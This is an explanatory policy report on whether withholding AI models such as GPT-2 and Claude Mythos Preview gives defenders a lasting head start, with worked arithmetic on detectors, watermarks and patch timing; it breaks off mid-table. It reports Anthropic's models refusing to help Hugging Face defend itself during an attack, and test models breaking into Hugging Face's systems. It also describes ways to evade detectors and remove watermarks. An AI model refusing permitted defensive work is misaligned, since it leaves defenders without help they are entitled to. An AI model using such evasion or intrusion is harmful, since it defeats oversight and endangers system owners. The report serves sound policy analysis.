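# Does delaying an AI model's release give defenders a lasting head start?

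## What a release delay is and what defenders could do with it

AI developers sometimes finish a model and then withhold it from the public for weeks or months so that defenders, the people who guard against its misuse, can prepare first. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of its new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause made it pressing to know whether such delays give defenders a lasting head start or only postpone the same trouble.

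The practice of delaying releases goes back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Afterwards, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry mostly preferred to test a model, add safeguards and release it. In April 2026 a developer again withheld a model, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The danger had changed from text that passes for human writing to computer break-ins. Defenders need different tools, and different help from the developer, to repair an operating system than to detect fake articles.

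### Ways of holding a model back

A *release delay* is a period in which a developer withholds a finished model from the general public. In a recent case, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while the company strengthened its protections against cyber misuse. OpenAI also agreed to postpone GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, according to the German broadcaster DW, though it objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) that the company held Mythos back for four months.

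*Staged release* means publishing weaker versions of a model first and the strongest last. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, releasing four versions of increasing size over nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). What people learn from a smaller version can then guide the decision about the next. Writers now often use the term for any release that begins with limited access, but that has different effects and is better called "limited release".

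In a *limited release*, chosen or vetted users get the model before the public does. Mythos Preview had a limited release under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI likewise reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In an *open-weight release*, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way but delayed the open release of its successor on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that keeps a model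 on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The delay before an open-weight release is therefore the developer's last chance to limit misuse by changing the model or controlling who can use it.

Only some of these arrangements give defenders a *head start*, which is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one from any source. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic model of release decisions, compares releasing to everyone, to defenders first, and to nobody. Only releasing to defenders first gives them a head start, because releasing to everyone equips both sides on the same day and releasing to nobody leaves both with the previous generation.

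In a plain release delay, nobody outside the developer can use the model until the delay ends. A delay helps outside defenders only if the developer shares something useful in the meantime, such as access to the model or samples of its output. Otherwise, any benefit has to come from the developer's own work.

### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders can use the delay to train a *detector*, a program that judges whether a machine or a person made a piece of content. The usual method is to collect many outputs from the *generator* (the model that produced the text, image, recording or video) and a similar set of human work, then train a classifier to tell them apart. This requires many samples but not the model itself, so OpenAI could publish outputs from all four versions of GPT-2 in May 2019 while still withholding two of them. Once the detector is trained, platforms, schools or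 newsrooms still have to install it and decide what to do with the content it flags, which takes longer than the training.

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal that a generator's operator puts into its output so that a program can recognise it later. One common method for text relies on how a language model picks each next word from a list of candidates. At every step, the operator uses a secret key to mark about half of the vocabulary as favoured, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick favoured words. Readers don't notice the difference, but a program with the key can count the favoured words. If it finds 70 in a passage of 100 words, where chance would give about 50, the passage very probably came from that generator.

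Watermarking requires control of the generator, so in practice the developer has to build it. A delay gives the developer time to check that the watermark does not make the writing worse, and to give platforms the detection program before unmarked text is in circulation. The watermark covers only that generator, so text from other operators' models is unmarked unless they add watermarks too.

The third use of the time is finding and fixing software flaws, for which defenders need the capable model itself or one close to it. Landolt and colleagues explain that after discovering a flaw, an attacker writes a working exploit and strikes, while a defender has to build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides start on the same day with the same model, the attacker tends to finish first.

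If both sides have a model at the level of Mythos Preview and can attempt one step a week, the success rates in *The Oracle's Gambit* imply that an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to develop a working exploit for a given flaw from scratch, and a defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. Installing the patch takes another nine weeks, a figure that Landolt and colleagues base on published data about how fast software companies fix known flaws. The success rates, however, come from a panel of language models playing security experts, so the order in which the two sides finish is more reliable than the number of weeks.

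A shipped patch also helps attackers, who can compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaw instead of searching for it from scratch. After the patch ships, anyone who has not updated is in more danger than before. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and reaching users. Early access to a model does not by itself shorten this gap.

### How to score a detector

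Most detectors give each item a score and flag it as machine-made if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose a detector reads six essays. The three machine-made ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three human ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags two of the three machine essays, so its *detection rate*, the share of machine-made items it flags, is 67%. It also flags one of the three human essays, so its *false positive rate*, the share of human-made items it wrongly flags, is 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would still catch two machine essays and flag no human ones. Lowering it to 0.35 would catch all three machine essays but still flag one human essay.

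*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The six essays make nine pairs of one machine essay and one human essay. The detector ranks eight of them correctly and gets one wrong, scoring the machine essay 0.4 and the human essay 0.6. Its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

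AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can overstate how well a detector works in practice. A detector with a high AUROC may still catch few machine-written texts if its user tolerates almost no false positives. False positives add up quickly when most of the material is human-written. Suppose a college receives 1,000 essays, 20 of them machine-written, and uses a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 18 machine-written essays and 49 human-written ones, so nearly three in four flagged essays are human-written. Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. Solaiman and colleagues did so on test sets that were half human-written and half machine-written, where guessing would score 50%.

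### Reckoning the head start

This report uses its own rule of thumb, not an established measure, to estimate how much a delay could help defenders. The head start is the length of the delay or the time until someone else offers an equal model, whichever is shorter, assuming defenders get what they need on the first day. Subtracting the time they need to build and deploy the defence gives the estimated benefit.

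Suppose a developer withholds a model for six months, a rival releases an equal one after four, and defenders need three months to prepare. The head start lasts four months, which leaves defenders one month to spare. Extending the delay to a year would add nothing, because the rival's release would still end the head start after four months. Cutting preparation to two months would leave two months to spare. If preparation took five months, attackers would have an equal model for a month before defenders were ready. A four-month lag is plausible, since AISI found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills.

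The same condition appears in formal dress in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release policy. There, early access for defenders creates an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before both the scheduled public release and the adversary's acquisition of a substitute. Commey treats deployment and acquisition as random, each with a constant chance of happening at any moment. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the delay lasts τ years, the chance that defenders are ready first is:

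μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If the three months and four months in the worked case are averages rather than certainties, this formula gives defenders a 55% chance of being ready in time instead of a guaranteed month to spare. An endless delay would raise that only to 57%. In Commey's own example, defenders take two years on average to deploy and adversaries take three months on average to find a substitute, which gives defenders an 11% chance of success in a one-year window. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much protection it provides.

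How long the head start lasts depends on what counts as an equal model. Commey asks whether a substitute is adequate for the particular task, so a rival that is worse at most things but as good at finding software flaws ends the head start for software. Attackers might also end it by stealing the original model, buying access to it through an intermediary, or training a copy on its answers. The developer can end it too, by releasing a different model from the one it withheld. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

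The sum also leaves out what everyone else loses while wider access is delayed. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, finds that this loss can justify a shorter period of exclusive use, even where a longer one would give defenders more time.

### Being ready and staying protected

The arithmetic only covers the time until attackers get an equal model, and a defence can fail after that. A defence is *lasting* if it still reduces harm once attackers have an equal model and have adapted to the defence. Suppose platforms install a detector a month before a release, and it catches nearly everything on release day. Two months later, a stronger generator that phrases things differently appears, and the detector starts to miss some of its text. Similarly, Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on the smaller versions of GPT-2 did worse on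 the larger ones. Attackers may not even need a new generator if rewording the text is enough to evade the detector or remove a watermark.

A defence can also arrive late and still last. If a patch comes out a month after attackers start exploiting a flaw, people may already have been harmed, but the patch closes that flaw on every machine that installs it, and a more capable model can't reopen it. This makes software repair the most plausible candidate for a lasting defence. Anthropic hopes it will provide one, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) speaks of enabling "a permanent advantage for defenders". That is a much stronger claim than saying defenders will be ready on time, because a stronger model may find flaws that its predecessor missed, and programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Defenders may therefore need early access again with every generation.

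## The case that a delay gives defenders useful time

Supporters of release delays mostly accept that attackers will get an equal model in the end. Their argument has three premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities spread. Once one developer has built a model that can break into computers, others will follow, and some of them will let anyone use it.
2. Defenders can do something useful before that happens.
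3. Some of what they do still reduces harm after attackers have caught up.

If all three are true, releasing the model to everyone on the first day gives up protection that a few months' delay would have provided. The argument only makes sense if the capability will eventually spread despite the delay, because otherwise nobody would need to prepare for it.

### The developers' reasons

In August 2019, OpenAI released the second-largest version of GPT-2 but continued to hold back the largest. It said it wanted to see how people used the smaller model, and it had asked four research institutions to study both. Cornell University, for example, was studying how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the University of Texas was studying how well detectors recognise GPT-2's text after someone retrains the model on a particular subject. OpenAI planned to release the largest version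 within a few months, but said that the institutions' findings or misuse of the smaller model could change that.

OpenAI wanted time to gather evidence as well as to build defences. The Cornell research gave it some cause for worry, as 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had helped to pick the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so its delay could work only while they held back too. Some developers did hold back. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, adopted a similar staged release.

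In 2026 Anthropic went further and gave defenders the withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", so the company offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This small group can protect many people, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it.

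One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, and the maintainers have since fixed it. This is good evidence that some defensive work lasts. Expert reviewers had missed the flaw all that time, so it might well have gone unfixed until an attacker had a model as good as Mythos Preview.

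Defenders would need many such repairs to gain the lasting advantage that Anthropic hopes for. The company expects securing the world's software to take perhaps years, while AI advances substantially within months. Its security researchers thought defenders would win in the long run, after a dangerous transition.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named the time before a capability spreads the *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She points out that each new best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic was offering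 the same performance for a tenth of that.

A government can monitor the few companies able to train the most advanced models. But misuse depends on a model reaching a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, and more and more people can afford to train one that does. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Stopping the spread of such models would require increasing surveillance and become less effective over time, so she would rather use the time before they spread.

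Much of what Toner proposes doesn't require access to the model. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems about the attacks they will soon face, plan for recovery, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. But they need to know what is coming, so a developer that withholds a model and keeps quiet about its abilities wastes part of the buffer. She sees two ways to lengthen it. Limited restrictions delay when attackers get the capability, and better forecasts let defenders start sooner without depriving anyone of the model.

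AISI applies similar reasoning to software, describing the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Defenders have this time even if a developer releases its closed model to everyone immediately, because the model comes with safeguards that nobody can enforce on an open-weight equivalent. Withholding the closed model adds protection only to the extent that attackers could get past its safeguards.

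Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt, which is also the purpose of Toner's limited restrictions. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability, however far it has spread. For example, if criminals use AI to write convincing scam emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise the emails, and keep false documents on its servers so that thieves can't trust what they steal. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest using the most advanced models for defence while everyone else has weaker ones.

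Some of this takes far longer than any developer is likely to wait. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its harms. A few months' delay might give a software company time to fix urgent flaws, but it is hardly enough for a country to pass and enforce a new law.

### Better access for defenders

*Differential access* means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, trace the term to a report they wrote in 2025, when both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They proposed that developers promote low-risk models widely, control access to riskier ones, and give the most dangerous only to a few defenders. Some defenders would always get access, because otherwise a hostile state that stole or built an equally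 capable model could use it against people who had no chance to prepare with one.

The proposal included a small coalition of organisations central to the software supply chain. It mentioned Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all later joined Project Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon still think Glasswing leaves most of the work undone. They compare restricting a model to a quarantine, which gives people time to develop a vaccine but doesn't cure anyone. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, then suffered a wave of deaths when it lifted its restrictions, because its vaccines were weaker and too few elderly people had taken them.

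Getting working tools to the organisations that most need them is the software equivalent of vaccination. A hospital can't do much with access to a powerful model if it has no staff to supervise the model or to test patches without interrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated flaw detection and patching for hospitals. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also call on the US government to lead, because they consider the companies' own programmes too limited.

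Ee and Kraprayoon support early access, so their reservations carry some weight. They acknowledge that restricting a model delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims about it harder to check, and divides those who have access from those who don't. They think the extra time is worth having only if somebody has a plan for using it.

### What developers do now

By late 2026, limited release had become a regular product. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red adds simulated attacks. Much of the higher tier's benefit is that it permits more requests. In OpenAI's own test, its specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while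 the standard model completed 1.5%, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

Permission matters because the safeguards that stop attackers also stop defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face fight the attack, it used a Chinese open-weight model instead (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). A public release with strict safeguards may therefore help defenders less than it seems to.

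In September, OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber features for testers that included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model would help defenders with less risk of misuse. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, at first only to selected Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These abilities are an understandable reason for OpenAI not to release the model to everyone on the same day.

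Similarly, Google lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions, and since October Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models.

All three companies are competing for security customers in a fast-growing market. Shao cites a forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion, and Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. A limited release is also good advertising. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, sees "elements of a publicity stunt" in the handling of Mythos Preview but allows that the caution may be justified (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). A developer loses little by delaying a model's release while the model is ahead of its competitors.

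Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. But caution need not be expensive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause.

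This gives developers a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their models are and to favour defenders who can pay over those who most need help, but it doesn't shorten the head start.

### Preparing outsiders and finishing safeguards

Developers also delay models to finish their own safeguards, and people often confuse this with giving defenders time. OpenAI did both with Astra. It limited the cyber features so that chosen defenders could use them first, and it separately postponed the whole model for some weeks after the Hugging Face break-in while it improved its monitoring and isolated its test systems. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview both to give its partners time to repair their software and because it had not yet developed safeguards good enough for a public release.

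The pause that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was meant to give it time to improve its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had stopped general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson equates this pause with a six-week delay announced that day, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, makes clear that the six weeks apply to the training of Anthropic's next model. Delaying training gives defenders no model to work with, although it may postpone when they need one.

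The release pause could still help outsiders. Anthropic has promised new models to the security professionals in its access programme, so they might be able to use a model that the public can't. If better classifiers stopped attackers from misusing the model, Anthropic could also release it to everyone, and defenders would still be ahead until someone published an open-weight equivalent. A delay meant to improve safeguards succeeds if they work better by the end, even if no outside defender has done anything in the meantime.

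### Whether a temporary advantage is worth having

BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* predicts that Project Glasswing will give well-resourced organisations only a temporary advantage, because the capability will keep spreading. Supporters of delay can accept that attackers will catch up and still argue that preventing harm in the meantime matters.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that a new model can find, and its maintainers can fix 100 a month. If attackers get the model on the same day as the maintainers, the number of open flaws falls from 1,000 to zero over ten months, averaging 500, for a total of 5,000 flaw-months of exposure. If the maintainers get a four-month head start, 600 flaws remain when attackers get the model, and the last one is fixed six months later. Exposure drops 64%, to 1,800 flaw-months, even though the maintainers still take ten months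 to fix everything.

The reduction in harm would probably be smaller than in this example, since an attacker may need only one open flaw and users take time to install fixes. But the example shows why a head start can be valuable even if it is too short to fix every flaw. This argument is weaker for detectors of machine-made text, because a detector gives no lasting protection once it stops working. Still, a few months of working detection could matter if they included an election.

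The reply also assumes that defenders can make real progress before the next dangerous model arrives. Toner doubts that they could if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats appeared at once, or if a new technique suddenly made models that people had already downloaded much better at hacking. She would still rather use whatever time there is as well as possible than try to keep the models out of reach indefinitely.

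## The case that the head start is short or empty

Critics of release delays make four independent arguments. They say that defences prepared for the withheld model won't suit the next one, that attackers will adapt to those defences, that rivals will give attackers an equally capable model anyway, and that withholding a model keeps it from most of the people who could use it for defence. Someone who thinks detectors work well, for example, can still believe that a rival will end the head start within weeks.

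### Defences that fit only one model

A detector trained on older models' text can fail on a new model even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained detectors on each company's earlier models, then tested them on scientific abstracts rewritten by that company's next model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught more than 99% of rewrites just before Meta released Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer.

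Detection stayed above 85% for 18 of the 20 new versions. The two failures came where the vocabulary had changed most, and a defender can measure that change only with samples of the new model's writing. The defender can also use those samples to retrain the detector, and detectors tested on the same model they were trained on caught nearly everything. A developer that delays its own model can supply samples from it, but not from a competitor's next model.

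The same problem arose in facial recognition. Fawkes, a program with more than 500,000 downloads, lets people alter their photos before posting them, so that systems trained on those photos fail to recognise them later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that once a company has copied the photos, their owners can't alter those copies. The alteration therefore has to fool every future system, and the company can defeat it by waiting for better technology. Watermarks have a similar weakness, because nobody can add a better watermark to text already in circulation.

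Software patches don't expire, but a better model can find more flaws, even if it is only a later version of the same model. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Maintainers who had fixed everything the first version found would have had reason to start looking again.

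### Attackers who move last

Attackers can also try to defeat a particular defence. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes detection as a game in which the defender "moves first" by publishing a detector. The evader sees the detector's verdicts and can keep changing a text until it passes. Retraining helps only until the evader adapts again, so the defender needs to find a way to move last. A release delay gives defenders longer to prepare their first move, but that helps little if the evader can always adapt to it.

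There is also a limit to how good any detector can be. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that the best possible detector's AUROC falls as machine text becomes statistically closer to human text. The proof measures closeness by the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Ren and colleagues give the corresponding limit on accuracy, for a test in which half the texts are human-written:

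accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

If the distance between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can judge more than 60% of single texts correctly, however long its makers had to prepare it. But current generators seem to be far from that limit. Ren and colleagues could separate human and machine text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, when they had suitable examples to train on. For now, the greater danger to detectors is that the text they judge changes after they are trained.

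*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that detection is almost always possible with enough samples. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a generator's product reviews and 40% of human ones. Judging a single review by that phrase gives the right answer 60% of the time. For an account with 25 independent reviews, checking whether most of them contain the phrase gives the right answer 85% of the time, and with 101 reviews, about 98%. This could help a shopping site judge an account, but it would not help a teacher who has only one essay.

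Ren and colleagues propose a detector that adapts to new models and rewording tools by learning from the texts people submit, without being told who wrote them. Texts from the same model or tool resemble one another, so a large batch can reveal a pattern that no single text would. The method worked well in their tests, though they warn that machine and human writing may converge and that recent text known to be human-written is hard to get. If the method works in practice, it supports updating detectors quickly after a release, which doesn't require a long delay beforehand.

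This argument is much weaker for software, because attackers can't get around a correct patch by rewording something.

### Rivals who don't wait

A developer can decide when to release its own model, but not when attackers get an equally capable one. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to improve security across government and business to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He also argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires the most advanced models, so withholding them still leaves many attackers with what they need.

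Competition makes the problem worse because a developer that expects its rivals to release soon has less reason to wait. If all developers reason this way, they will all release soon. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* described Chinese developers as forging ahead while some American ones slowed their releases over security. However, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, also limited its release at first, giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

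The head start from Mythos Preview soon looked short. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. But within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

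That did not mean attackers had an equal model, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave more permissive versions only to vetted defenders. Anthropic's own researchers put the end of the head start later. In September, five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had reached malicious actors. Five months is less than Anthropic expected but long enough to repair a good deal of software. Rival models therefore limit what a delay can achieve, but they do not show that it achieves nothing.

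### Defenders who never get the model

Soon after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued for giving defenders the generator itself. The paper introduced Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles and was also the best detector of those articles. It concluded that if developers kept such generators private, there would be "little recourse" against attacks.

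Rowan Zellers gave the team's reasons in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*:

- The largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford to build something bigger.
- Grover was not yet very dangerous, because its long articles were fairly easy to detect and propagandists would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message.
- Researchers needed the model's weights to turn it into a detector and to study how attackers might use it. A website that let them query the model without downloading it would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of their work.

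Zellers complained that OpenAI had let journalists see its best model while at first offering researchers only a demonstration of a weaker one. But his own team also restricted access, publishing the smaller versions of Grover and sharing the largest only with more than 30 research teams that applied. In this report's terms that was a limited release, so the Grover case is an argument against keeping a model from researchers, but it is compatible with keeping it from the public. Zellers was unhappy with the arrangement because checking applicants took time and his team had made up the rules by itself.

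The same argument returned in cybersecurity in 2026, when Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argued that open models give defenders the same kind of capability attackers can get, instead of concentrating it in a few rich organisations. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers, inspect how it works and avoid sending sensitive data to an outside company. Hugging Face also thinks an open community is better at finding flaws, checking them, coordinating the response and distributing fixes, because a closed vendor is a single point of failure. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

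Three months later, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to fight the break-in on its systems. Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, wrote in The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong* that the incident was a clear example of how open models make defence easier. It is a good example of safeguards blocking a defender, but weaker evidence against limited release, since vetted access to a more permissive model could also have solved the problem and an open release would have given up the head start.

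### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has questioned how much harm the limited release of Mythos prevented. On 6 October 2026 he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the model's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought this would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He considered GLM-5.3 about as capable, and more than a month after Z.ai published its weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

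By the end of the month, after a wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks, Lambert (2026) had become less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he said he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He no longer knew whether "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For instance, an exploit that works through a malicious website harms nobody until someone visits the site.

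The calm after GLM-5.3's release doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos had been openly released in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws that attackers could have exploited in April. We would therefore expect a quiet first month whether the delay had worked or had never been needed. A month is also a short time to judge by, because victims may not notice or report a break-in for weeks.

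The October disclosures are ambiguous too. Defenders find and report many flaws, so a sudden rise in disclosures may mean that repairs are speeding up. Lambert saw reports of overstretched emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. The number of successful attacks and the damage they did would be better evidence for either side than the number of flaws.

### Reaching the right defenders

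Supporters of limited release reply that not every defender needs the model, since a few organisations can repair the software that almost everyone uses. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models.

But important software also depends on people outside those organisations. Volunteers maintain many of the small components in larger products, and an attacker can use a flaw in one component to reach everyone who installed it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the dual use gap* warns that open-source maintainers, small organisations and local governments may lack the tools, expertise or capacity to respond, even if AI improves defence faster than attack. Attackers can try one technique on thousands of weak targets, while defenders have to make a fix work with each target's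 mix of old and new software.

Publishing the model would give a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings a long list of flaws but no extra time to fix them. Money and skilled help would be more useful. In June 2026 OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software. A limited release can include volunteers if somebody fixes the flaws for them, but access to the model alone is not enough.

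### Counting only the lasting work

A middle position is that a delay is worth only the lasting work people do during it. Lambert came close to this in April in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He called it a "total blessing" that open models take six to 18 months to match closed ones, but rejected relying on a single private company to secure the world's infrastructure. He asked how much of the most important software people could clean up with months of private access to Mythos, and what would never get fixed.

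On this view, two months in which maintainers fix 200 serious flaws and distribute the fixes are worth more than a year in which they collect reports and fix 20. Timing still matters, because maintainers might have made the same repairs later anyway, and the head start prevents harm by letting them finish before attackers exploit the flaws.

Taken strictly, the position gives no credit for temporary protection, even from a detector that works through an election. That seems too harsh, but it's hard to justify a year's delay with a detector that will stop working soon after release. The position is also harder to apply in advance than afterwards, because a developer has to decide whether to wait before it knows what defenders will achieve. The developer could at least publish how many flaws defenders have repaired, and stop waiting when progress stalls.

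### What would settle the disagreement

The sides disagree about four matters of fact. The first two matter most for detectors and watermarks, and the last two for software repair:

1. **Whether defences carry over to new generators.** If detectors prepared for one model go on catching most text from later ones, including competitors' models, the time spent on them is well used. If they often collapse, critics are right that a delay gives only brief protection, and defenders would gain more from prompt samples of every new model.
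2. **Whether defences survive an adversary.** Supporters need detectors and watermarks to keep working after people have tried to defeat them. If cheap rewording is enough, these defences catch mainly careless users, and more preparation before release won't change that.
3. **How long exclusivity lasts.** A gap of many months before attackers can use an equal model favours delay, provided that defenders need less time than that. If an equal model without effective safeguards usually appears within weeks, critics are right that the developer's own release date hardly matters.
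4. **Whether defenders can use the time.** If maintainers repair flaws and users install the fixes before attackers catch up, early access has done its job. If reports pile up unrepaired, or the people who most need help never get it, the head start is empty however long it lasts.

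## What the nine-month delay of GPT-2 produced

GPT-2 is the only model whose developer completed a staged release with detection among its stated aims. The release therefore provides early evidence on whether defences work against new generators, hold up against an adversary, and are ready before an equally capable model appears. It provides little evidence about repairing software.

### Four sizes in nine months

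OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million and had no schedule for releasing the rest. It called the decision an experiment, accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss it again in six months. The wait was mainly meant to give AI researchers time to talk about what such models might do.

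OpenAI made detection part of its plan in May, when it adopted the staged release. Along with the second model, it published a simple detector and sample outputs from all four model sizes, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings. It also began sharing the two larger models with partners in AI and security.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version the public could download | New help with detection |
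|---|---|---|
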